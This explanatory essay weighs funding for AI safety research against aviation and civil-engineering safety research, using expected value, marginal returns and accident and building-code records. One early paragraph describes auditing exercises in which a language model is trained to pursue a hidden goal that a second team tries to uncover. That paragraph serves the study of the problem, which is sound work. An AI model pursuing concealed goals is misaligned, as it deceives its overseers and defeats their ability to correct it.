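# Dividing research money between AI safety and established safety fields such as aviation and civil engineering

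## What is being compared, and the tools for comparing it

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Established safety fields, such as aviation and civil engineering, have long records of accidents and failures that people can use to judge safety measures. Governments, foundations and companies fund both kinds of research, and money a funder gives to one is not available for the other. Economists, philosophers and grant-makers have developed a small set of tools for deciding how to divide such a budget.

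The two kinds of research differ most in their evidence. Aircraft have crashed and buildings have collapsed often enough for investigators to count the deaths and identify the causes, whereas the catastrophe that worries AI safety researchers has never happened.

### What the research consists of

Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two worst cases in an interview with Gilson (2026). In one, AI gives a person or group the power to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered virus. In the other, an AI system far more capable than people wipes them out, perhaps without malice. Work on misuse includes testing whether a system gives real help with a biological weapon, and building filters that block such help. Work on unintended goals often involves one team training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a hidden goal. A second team, which does not know the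 goal, tries to find it by questioning the model and examining its internal workings. If the second team succeeds, developers have some reason to hope that the same methods would expose a hidden goal that arose by accident.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, funds research on in-flight fires, icing, composite materials and the turbulence that aircraft leave behind them. It also funds research on runway overruns. Some airports have no room for a safety area of standard length beyond the runway, so in the 1990s the agency began research on a substitute, a bed of material that crushes under the wheels and slows the aircraft. A standard bed stops most aircraft that leave the runway at up to 70 knots, about 80 miles per hour. According to the FAA's *Engineered Material Arresting System (EMAS)*, such beds have stopped 26 aircraft with 497 people aboard. In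 one case, described in the FAA's *Boosting Runway Safety*, a regional jet carrying 34 people failed to take off at Yeager Airport in West Virginia in January 2010, rolled into the bed and stopped short of a drop of several hundred feet. Nobody was hurt. The count of 497 is a starting point for estimating lives saved, but it is not itself that estimate, since many people survive overruns without a bed.

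Civil engineering has similar cases. The 1994 Northridge earthquake, near Los Angeles, cracked the welded joints between beams and columns in many steel-framed buildings. Engineers had expected these joints to bend without breaking. A federally funded programme then tested full-size joints in laboratories, and its results went into new design guidelines.

All of this is research. Running a safety system costs far more, since it includes paying inspectors and air traffic controllers and buying radar and concrete. AAAE's *Airport Alert*, a bulletin for airport executives, reports that Congress gave the FAA 290 million dollars for research, engineering and development in fiscal year 2026. Acting administrator Christopher Rocheleau had asked for 22 billion dollars for the whole agency. A funder choosing between AI safety and aviation research is dividing only research money. The fact that air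 traffic control saves lives doesn't show that aviation research deserves that money, because research is only one part of the system that saves them.

Budget lines also make "safety research" look like a clearer category than it is. *Aviation Research and Development* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that until February 2025 the FAA had no written criteria for which projects counted as safety research, and that staff relied on professional judgement. Their list included grants to train pilots and mechanics. AI safety research is also hard to define, because work that makes a system more reliable can make it more useful and so more widely used.

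### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics often call AI safety research speculative, and its researchers often object to the word. They disagree partly because "speculative" can express three separate doubts.

An AI catastrophe has not happened, and neither have some of the harms that aviation regulators study. The FAA pays for tests of whether 5G phone signals disturb radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground, although investigators have traced no airliner crash to that cause. Few people would call those tests a waste, since their purpose is to prevent such a crash before one happens.

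The probability of an AI catastrophe is also in doubt. Engineers who worry about altimeters can put one beside a transmitter, measure the interference, and combine the result with known figures for landings in poor visibility. Nobody can make a similar measurement for an AI catastrophe, so the published probabilities rest on argument and expert judgement. The lack of a measurement does not make the probability zero, but it does mean that two careful people can hold very different estimates and neither can use past data to refute the other.

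It can also be unclear whether a problem can be solved, even when the harm it causes is certain. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but which many scientists believe is very hard to prevent. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts such problems with giving a laptop to every child, which would be hard but whose cost an analyst could estimate fairly well. When nobody knows how much work a solution needs, its cost is also unknown, which makes it hard to rank projects in the usual way, by the ratio of benefits to costs.

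Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk, each with different assumptions. In about a third of them the best amount was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because the spending did nothing to reduce it. It helps to keep these two doubts separate because they call for different evidence. Better forecasting can help estimate the size of the risk, but finding out whether the research works requires trying it or studying how similar research has fared.

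### Expected value and the price of a small risk

Expected value is the usual tool for comparing a sure benefit with an uncertain one. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project that is certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. So does a project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 99 per cent chance of saving none. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way. It treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a sure reduction of 10 per cent, but concedes that a risk-averse funder may not value the two equally. Much of the dispute over AI safety is about whether expected value is still a good guide when the probability is a guess.

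US agencies weigh lives against dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people are willing to pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value would be 14.2 million dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives that amount as the current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was 9.1 million dollars. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and adjusts the result each year for prices and real incomes.

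The figure of 14.2 million dollars is the most that small reductions in risk are worth, per death prevented, to the people who receive them. By this standard, a measure is worth having if it prevents deaths for less than that amount each. The figure does not measure the worth of a named person or the cost of saving a life. Other sources use rounder numbers. Jones uses 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of one death is worth 100,000 dollars. Using 10 million instead of 14 million makes little difference when comparing the two kinds of research, because it changes the value of a life saved in an aircraft and the value of a life saved from an AI system by the same proportion.

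### The next dollar

Funders who ask what a field has achieved are asking about its average value, which is the good done by all the money spent so far divided by that money. Decisions about new money depend on marginal value, the good that the next dollar will do, which can be enormously different. In a talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared doing good to mining for gold. The first people to arrive pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and eventually every ounce takes heavy machinery. One of his examples was mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it and left less effective options for the next donor. He also said that the first book on superintelligence matters much more than the 101st.

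Cotton-Barratt raised a further complication in an essay on returns to research. The average value of research would be the right measure if work that nobody does now could never be done later. Usually somebody does it a few years later, so funding it now brings the discovery forward, and the value of the funding is the benefit enjoyed in the years gained. This makes aviation research worth less than the field's famous record suggests, since the industry has its own reasons to solve many of its problems eventually. For AI safety, the size of this reduction depends on timing. If a dangerous system might arrive before the delayed research does, a few years' delay could eliminate all of the research's value.

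Cotton-Barratt also separates two meanings of "priority" in the talk. A problem can deserve a very large share of the world's total spending and still be a poor place for the next dollar, because it already has most of the money it should get. Jones's claim that the right amount for AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" concerns the total. It supports spending more of national income on AI risk, but it doesn't show how the next dollar for AI safety research compares with the next dollar for fire research.

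### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Almost nobody can estimate marginal value directly for a whole field, so analysts break it into parts. Holden Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, published in 2014, listed three qualities that make a cause promising for a donor: importance, tractability and how crowded the cause already is. He had begun to use them around 2013 at GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded, and he warned that his team could judge all three only at "fairly low resolution". In late 2014 Cotton-Barratt gave the list a mathematical form, which 80,000 Hours adopted. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, sets it out as a product of three ratios:

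Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per % of the problem solved, tractability is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

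Suppose a field spends 200 million dollars a year on a problem, and solving the whole problem would be worth 100 billion dollars. If spending 1 per cent more, or 2 million dollars, would solve a tenth of 1 per cent of the problem, the gain would be worth 100 million dollars. Each extra dollar would therefore do about 50 dollars of good.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any problem. It is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and it can mislead in some known ways. 80,000 Hours points out that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of it. An advocate could make aviation look strong by assessing only runway overruns, or weak by assessing the whole industry, and could do the same with AI safety. The definition of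 the problem also has to stay the same across the three ratios. Counting all the harm that AI might do under importance, but only the budgets of a few non-profit groups under neglectedness, inflates the result.

### Logarithmic returns

Using the formula to make predictions requires an assumption about how progress depends on money. The usual assumption is that progress rises with the logarithm of spending, so every doubling of the budget brings the same gain. Increasing the budget from $100 million to $200 million then achieves as much as increasing it from $1 billion to $2 billion.

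Suppose the share of a problem solved, P, depends on spending, S, as P = k ln S + c, where k and c are constants. The progress made by one more dollar is the slope, k/S. If solving the whole problem is worth V, the marginal value of a dollar is Vk/S. If two fields have the same V and k, but one spends 1 billion dollars and the other 100 million, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller field. Much of the argument for neglected causes relies on this result, which assumes that V and k are the same in both fields.

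Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might be logarithmic by imagining a field with many problems, whose difficulty ranges from trivial to immense and is unrelated to how useful their solutions are. Researchers solve the easy ones first. If about as many problems cost $10 million to solve as cost $1 million, solving the harder group brings about the same benefit for ten times the money, so returns are logarithmic. The empirical evidence is less precise. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may be only part of the reason.

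The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field, which is a problem when comparing a young field with an old one. Cotton-Barratt expects early returns to be higher than the logarithm implies and late returns to be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. Under square-root returns, with other things equal, extra money is worth only about 3.2 times as much (the square root of 10) in a field with a tenth of the funding. Returns can even rise at first if nothing works below some minimum scale. 80,000 Hours thinks this is rare for whole problem areas and more likely inside single organisations.

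Tractability may differ between fields too, but in the essay that derived the formula, Cotton-Barratt argues that it usually varies less than the other two factors. In his model it equals p/ln(y/z), where z is the money spent so far and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, raising the estimate of the effort needed from 100 times the effort to date to 10,000 times only halves tractability. In a trial case, he estimated that an extra dollar spent on nuclear fusion would produce 22 dollars of benefit, assuming annual spending of 5 billion dollars, a benefit of 1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success by 100 times the present effort. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion about how much tractability can vary.

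No logarithm reduces the effect of p, the probability that the research succeeds. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful to have and which almost nobody works on, but which is impossible. If AI safety research has almost no chance of working, its small budget is not a reason to fund it.

### A worthwhile use and the best use

Cost-benefit analysis tests whether the money value of an action's benefits exceeds its costs. A safety measure that costs 4.7 million dollars for each expected death it prevents passes easily, since the department values preventing a death at 14.2 million. Its benefit-cost ratio, benefits divided by costs, is about 3.

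A government that can raise more money may have reason enough to fund a project if it passes the test. A funder with a fixed budget also has to compare it with other uses of the money. Suppose another project prevents one expected death for every 1.42 million dollars, a benefit-cost ratio of 10. With 142 million dollars, the funder could prevent about 30 deaths through the first project or 100 through the second. Both projects pass the test, but choosing the first would result in about 70 more deaths.

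Research money should go to the field with the higher return on the next dollar, and that return changes as a field receives more money. Showing that aviation research is worth more than it costs therefore does not show that it should get the money, and neither does showing that AI safety research would be worthwhile at ten times its present size. A donor who is small relative to both fields can give everything to the one with the higher return. A donor large enough to use up the best projects in one field should stop giving to it when the next dollar there does no more good than a dollar in the other.

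People who accept all of these tools still reach three different conclusions. Some would fund the established fields first, because the returns there are based on counted deaths and tested remedies, and a large estimate built from guesses should not outrank them. Others would fund AI safety first, because they think the possible loss is so great, and the field so small, that even a modest chance of success outweighs a well-measured return. For example, Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016 80,000 Hours, using its baseline assumptions, rated work on AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. 80,000 Hours did not rate aviation, and its measure of importance gave great weight to future generations. A third group would divide the money, either because returns fall in each field as its budget grows or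 because nobody knows which assumptions are right.

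## The case for aviation and structural safety research

The argument for funding the established fields first is that people who work in them find out when they are wrong. When an aircraft crashes or a building falls, investigators work out why, and engineers change the design. If the change does not help, investigators see the same kind of accident again. A funder of this research supports a process with a long record of saving lives, and can check later whether the money did any good. Supporters of this position can accept that other risks may be larger and still hold that money should go first to work whose effects people can measure.

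### From an accident to a rule

Fires in aircraft lavatories illustrate the process and its delays. In July 1973, a fire that started in a lavatory filled a Boeing 707 with smoke as it approached Paris, and 123 people died. The following year, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended automatic fire extinguishers for lavatory waste bins. An extinguisher cost less than $50 and was simple to install. The FAA decided that lesser measures were enough and ordered airlines to inspect and repair certain bins so that they would contain a fire, and to remove likely sources of ignition.

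On 2 June 1983 an in-flight cabin fire near Cincinnati killed 23 people. Three weeks later another cabin fire broke out on the ground at Tampa, but everyone escaped unhurt. FAA inspectors then surveyed the waste bins in the airline fleet. The FAA proposed smoke detectors in lavatories and galleys, an automatic extinguisher in every lavatory bin, and more hand extinguishers in the cabin. It issued the final rule in 1985, eleven years after the NTSB had recommended the extinguishers.

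Research often informs the safety rules that follow accidents. In 1984, analysts at the federal standards laboratory now called NIST published a model of major aircraft fires. They estimated how much extra time passengers would have to escape if airlines covered seat foam with a fire-blocking layer, and compared the benefit with the layer's cost and weight. The FAA required such layers the same year. A little extra time can save many people, because many crashes are survivable. Researchers working for the FAA and Transport Canada examined 1,036 airliner accidents between 1968 and 2007 and classed 672 as survivable.

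The process also continues after a remedy is in use. Crews used to fly sound aircraft into mountains or the sea because they did not know where they were, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. Engineers developed a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with this system working had ever had such an accident. That record has since ended. In 2012 a captain on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the warnings, apparently believing them false, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 45 people aboard.

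The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how pilots' voluntary reports revealed that some alerts seemed wrong or too cautious and that crews were starting to ignore them. Analysts identified the conditions that triggered these alerts, the industry made two changes, and pilots then reported fewer unnecessary alerts. Supporters of the established fields value this kind of correction, in which people kept checking whether the alert system worked even after it had been a success.

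### How far the death rate has fallen

According to GAO, two national commissions recommended in 1997 cutting the US aviation accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. The FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team that year. The team studies accidents and reports of lesser incidents, and airlines voluntarily adopt the remedies it develops. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 of them. According to the FAA, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

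Nobody could calculate that percentage from the deaths in those two years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on US air carriers in 1996, 1 in 1998 and 3 in 2008. Deaths are now so rare that one crash can account for most of the deaths in a decade. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) therefore uses "full planeload equivalents", which count each crash as the fraction of people aboard who died, whatever the size of the aircraft. By this measure, the 65 accidents between 2000 and 2022 add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

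The FAA credits the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and there is no comparison group to separate these causes. Worldwide figures give a rough idea of what might have happened without the team. Werfelman (2024) reports a study by US researchers, which found that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight had fallen by about half in each decade since the late 1960s. If the United States had followed that trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50 per cent. The US risk fell further than this, which is consistent with the team having made a difference but does not prove it.

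The table below gives the risks from that study, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. They include deaths from deliberate attacks. The last column applies each risk to the roughly 5 billion passengers who flew in 2025.

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding | Deaths a year among 5 billion passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 14,300 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 6,700 |
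| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3,800 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1,900 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 630 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 365 |

If flying were still as dangerous as it was around 1970, about 13,900 more passengers would die each year. At 14.2 million dollars per death, the US government's current value of a statistical life, preventing those deaths is worth almost 200 billion dollars a year. This figure overstates the value of research, because fewer people would fly if flying were that dangerous, and because better engines, training and air traffic control all contributed. Even if research accounts for only 1 per cent of the benefit, it is worth about 2 billion dollars a year.

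Flying has continued to get safer, though unevenly. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, and 394 people died aboard, about twice the five-year average of 198. Most of them, 241 people, died in the crash of Air India flight 171.

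ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports a similar number of deaths, with 387 in 2025, up from 296 in 2024. But it counted 4 fatal accidents in 2025, down from 10, while IATA counted 8, up from 7. The two bodies include different kinds of flights and define an accident differently, so even in a field with excellent records, whether 2025 was better than 2024 can depend on the definition.

### One failure in a billion hours

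Aviation regulators assess whether a new aircraft is safe before it enters service. In the United States and Europe, they require manufacturers to make any failure that would destroy an aircraft "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

The number came from accident records. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different failures capable of destroying it, and divided the risk equally among them:

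(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of failure. An aircraft with 100 such types of failure, each exactly at the limit, would still suffer one catastrophe every 10 million hours on average.

No manufacturer could prove by test flying that it had met this target, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. All the world's airliners together would need about ten years, assuming an average flight of two and a half hours. Engineers therefore rely on analysis. They list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. For each catastrophe, they work backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, a method called fault tree analysis. They then estimate how likely the catastrophe is by combining the failure rates of individual parts, which they take from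 tests and years of service.

Suppose an aircraft has three separate flight-control channels and needs only one to fly. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in that hour is 1 in a billion. But suppose one in every thousand failures of a channel has a cause, such as a fire or a shared design error, that disables the other two as well. The chance of losing all three is then at least 1 in a million, a thousand times higher. Much of the work is searching for such shared causes. Regulators also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

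Once an aircraft is in service, airlines report failed parts, manufacturers compare the real failure rates with the ones they assumed, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. Harmless failures also provide evidence, so engineers can correct their estimates before a failure kills someone. Software is harder to assess this way because design errors do not cause failures at a steady rate. Regulators therefore examine how developers wrote and tested the program instead of asking for a failure probability.

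### The reliability index

Structural engineers face a similar problem. Most buildings are also one of a kind, so engineers cannot test many copies of a building until some collapse. They instead test steel, concrete and joints, and they have long records of wind, snow and the loads that people and furniture place on floors. The reliability index combines this information into a single number.

Both the strength of a part, R, and the greatest load it will meet, S, are uncertain. If both follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, and are independent, the index is

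β = (mean of R − mean of S) ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations, which measure the spread of each quantity. The index is the average safety margin divided by the uncertainty about that margin. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a standard normal distribution lying more than β standard deviations below its average.

For example, suppose columns of a certain design can carry 200 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the heaviest load in 50 years averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15. The margin averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 33.5, so the index is about 3.0. The probability of failure is about 1 in 740 over 50 years, or roughly 3 in 100,000 a year.

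An index of 3.0 is also the basic target for ordinary buildings in ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for design loads, on which US building codes rely. It applies to parts that would fail gradually, without the failure spreading. For failures that would be sudden and bring down much of the building, the target is 4.0, or about 7 in 10 million a year. The target for earthquakes is looser, a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, because preventing collapse in the rarest and strongest earthquakes would be very expensive. The basic target of 3 in 100,000 a year equals about 3 in a billion per hour. So two professions with different methods and histories have settled on similar figures for a single part or failure.

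The calculated probability leaves out design errors, careless construction and neglect, which cause many of the worst collapses, so it does not describe how often buildings really fail. Even a code with a well-chosen reliability index cannot protect people in a building that does not follow it. The partial collapse of Champlain Towers South, a block of flats near Miami, in June 2021 killed 98 people. Federal investigators found that the original design of its pool deck had not met the building code of its day.

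### What modern building codes save

*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (Porter, Dash and colleagues, 2019), a study for the congressionally chartered National Institute of Building Sciences, contains the best-known estimate of what building codes achieve. In part of the study, the researchers compared the 2018 model codes with design practices from about 1990. They estimated how much less damage floods, hurricanes and earthquakes would do in the long run to one year's worth of new US buildings if builders followed the newer codes, and compared the savings with the extra cost of construction.

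The National Institute of Building Sciences (2020) estimates that building rules save 11 dollars for every dollar spent. The rules cost builders about 1 billion dollars for each year of new construction, roughly 1 per cent of construction costs, and save society about 13 billion. The ratio is 11 rather than 13 because the study rounded the totals. Earthquake rules save 12 dollars per dollar spent, hurricane rules 10 and flood rules 6.

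Preventing deaths and injuries accounts for a small share of these savings. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) attributes about 1 billion of the 7 billion dollars saved by earthquake rules, or 14 per cent, to preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. Most of the rest comes from avoided property damage, living expenses and lost business. The breakdowns for hurricane and flood rules include no deaths or injuries. If a funder counted only harm to people, the return on earthquake rules would fall from 12 dollars per dollar spent to less than 2, and the return on all the rules together would be close to 1. For some other measures, most of the savings come from preventing harm to people. Federal grants for wind protection, which paid for safe rooms among other things, returned about 5 dollars per dollar spent, and 89 per cent of that came from preventing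 deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress.

The ratio also depends on how much future savings count, since buildings last for decades. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a dollar saved in 30 years is worth 55 cents today, but at 7 per cent it is worth 13 cents. The institute questions whether the government's standard rate of 7 per cent makes economic and ethical sense. Another reason for caution is that the International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped manage the project and supplied reviewers for the work on code adoption. Porter and colleagues say the funders' input was "merely informative".

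These ratios measure the return on adopting building codes, not the return on research. The costs are those of constructing stronger buildings, and they exclude the laboratory tests, earthquake records and failed buildings from which engineers learned what to put in the codes. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) compares 2018 codes with 1990-era design, and researchers were only partly responsible for the difference.

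Research could still have a very high return. Suppose research was responsible for a tenth of the improvement, and funding it brought the improvement forward by one year. Since the newer codes yield a net benefit of about $12 billion for each year of construction, the research would be worth about $1.2 billion. If it cost $100 million, it would have returned $12 for every dollar spent. No study has measured research's share of the improvement or how much sooner funding brought it about. Supporters can fairly reply that both guesses are narrower than those needed for a hazard that has never occurred, and that a historian of building codes could improve them.

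### The price of a year of life

Analysts have tried to compare safety spending across fields using a single unit. The classic attempt, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States and converted each result, as far as possible, into the net cost of saving one year of life. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

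Several of the cheapest measures to prevent injuries were for aircraft. Automatic fire extinguishers in lavatory bins cost $16,000 per year of life saved, fire-blocking seat cushions $17,000 and lavatory smoke detectors $30,000. Costs for buildings varied much more. Strengthening old brick buildings in San Francisco to Los Angeles standards cost $21,000 per year of life saved, but tripling the wind resistance of new buildings cost $2.6 million, and strengthening buildings in earthquake zones generally cost $18 million. A funder who gives to structural safety without choosing among projects could pay several hundred times more than necessary for each year of life saved.

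These figures are in 1993 dollars and would be a little more than twice as large today. If a passenger has 40 years left to live, valuing each death prevented at 14.2 million dollars works out to about 355,000 dollars per year of life. By that standard, the three aircraft measures were worth roughly five to ten times what they cost.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) criticized both the data and politicians' use of them. Nine of the ten most expensive measures on the list controlled toxic substances, and regulators had never put any of those nine into effect. The most expensive, which would have limited chloroform from paper mills at a cost of $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been formally proposed. Some measures appeared more than once because different analysts had studied them. The method also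 left out benefits other than lives saved, such as preventing illness and protecting nature.

Much of Heinzerling's article concerns a second study, in which Tengs and John Graham claimed that moving money to cheaper measures would save 60,200 more lives a year. She found that 79 of the study's 90 environmental measures had never come into force, which means much of the money it proposed to move was not being spent. Anyone who wants to move money between kinds of safety research should first check that the money is being spent.

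Her objections weaken the comparison with toxin control much more than they weaken the aircraft figures. The FAA did require the extinguishers, detectors and seat cushions, but the figures came from forecasts of what these measures would do. They also cover only the cost of installing a known remedy and exclude the cost of the research that found it.

A later estimate for aviation, from 2001, is in a similar range. *Cost-effectiveness of automated external defibrillators on airlines* estimated that carrying defibrillators, which restart a stopped heart, costs 35,300 dollars per year of healthy life gained on aircraft with more than 200 passengers. Extending them to aircraft with 100 to 200 passengers would cost 40,800 dollars for each additional year. Both figures are good value by US standards. But defibrillators treat sick passengers rather than prevent crashes, so by then a cost-effective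 safety measure on aircraft could have little to do with the dangers of flying.

### How many lives are left to save

As a safety field succeeds, it gradually uses up its best opportunities. In the five years to 2025, an average of 198 people a year died aboard commercial aircraft worldwide. If preventing one death is worth 14.2 million dollars, preventing all of them would be worth about 2.8 billion dollars a year, or 5.6 billion based on the 394 deaths in 2025. No research programme could prevent them all, but one that permanently prevented a tenth of the average number would be worth 280 million dollars a year, or about 9 billion dollars in total with future benefits discounted at 3 per cent a year.

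Preventing every death on US passenger airlines alone would be worth far less. Their last major crash before January 2025 was in February 2009. The 64 deaths aboard the airliner in the 2025 crash average 4 a year over those 16 years, valued at 57 million dollars a year. Counting the few other deaths would raise that figure slightly, but it would still be smaller than the FAA's annual research budget.

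Supporters of aviation research can object that this ceiling is too low. It leaves out injuries, wrecked aircraft, the growth of air travel, and private flying, which kills many more Americans than the airlines do. Most importantly, it includes only the deaths that still occur, not those that would occur if the research stopped and safety declined. This last objection is a good reason to maintain the field but a weaker reason to expand it, because it concerns the value of current spending rather than additional spending.

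Preventing many of the remaining deaths may also require no new knowledge. IATA reports 0.72 accidents per million flights among its member airlines in 2025 and 3.09 among other airlines. The rate was 7.86 in Africa and 0.16 in North Asia. Investigators completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports due for 2019–2023 as international rules require, and only 19 per cent in Africa. Airlines with poor records could improve a great deal by copying those with good ones, which requires trained inspectors and money for maintenance more than it requires research.

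Earthquake safety has much more room for improvement than aviation safety. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters counted about 750,000 deaths from earthquakes and the tsunamis they caused between 1998 and 2017. That is around 37,000 a year, or nearly 190 times the recent annual average aboard commercial aircraft. Tsunamis killed some of these people, but most died in or beside collapsing buildings. If aviation has few deaths left to prevent, a funder might reasonably move money from aviation to building safety and stay within the established fields.

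It is much less certain that research is what those buildings lack, because engineers already knew that buildings like the ones that collapsed in Turkey and Bangladesh were dangerous. The earthquakes of February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, which had a modern seismic code. Many of the buildings that fell predated the code, and others did not comply with it. A 2018 government amnesty had let owners pay to legalise buildings that lacked proper permits. In Bangladesh in 2013, more than 1,100 people died when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. Its owner had added floors without permission, and managers had sent employees back to work the day after cracks appeared.

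The seismologists Nicholas Ambraseys and Roger Bilham calculated in 2011 that 83 per cent of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes over the previous three decades had occurred in poor countries that were more corrupt than their income would predict. The effects of corruption and poverty are hard to separate in such data, because buildings can also be weak when strong ones cost too much. In either case, more research on steel joints would do little to protect people whose builders leave out the steel.

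Some research could ease this problem. Engineers could look for cheaper ways to strengthen mud-brick and masonry houses, or quicker ways to tell which of a city's thousands of concrete buildings will collapse. In the United States, the National Institute of Building Sciences lists as an open question whether owners should ignore, repair or demolish thousands of vulnerable concrete and steel-framed buildings. Economists could study which inspection systems resist bribery. The case for structural research today is probably strongest for work of this sort, but the record of building codes in rich countries is little evidence of whether it would succeed.

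### The cost of keeping a good record

Much of aviation safety consists of small tasks done thousands of times, and remedies need attention long after people have stopped worrying about the original danger. In 2025, forty years after the rule on lavatory extinguishers, the FAA found that some of them might leak on two types of propeller aircraft. According to PolicyRisk (2025), the FAA ordered operators to weigh the extinguishers on 77 aircraft and replace any that had become too light. The inspections would cost an estimated $85 per aircraft, or about $6,500 in total.

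The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when people do the larger tasks badly. In August 2018 the FAA described US commercial aviation as safer than ever. Less than three months later, a 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

In both cases, software designed to push the aircraft's nose down in rare conditions did so repeatedly because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so they did not class such a malfunction as catastrophic, and the strictest requirements for backup systems did not apply. The calculation of one failure in a billion hours depends on engineers classifying the failure correctly.

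The usual process of correction began after the first 737 MAX crash, but it moved too slowly. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. Aviation engineers had known for decades that relying on a single sensor was dangerous, so they would have learned little from more research, but a more independent review of Boeing's assumptions might have saved 346 people.

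On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 64 people on the jet and 3 soldiers. The NTSB found that a helicopter route passed as little as 75 feet below the path of aircraft descending to one of the runways. In records of earlier flights, it also found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had a national programme for finding dangers in this sort of data before anyone died, but nobody with the authority to move the route had acted on more than three years of evidence.

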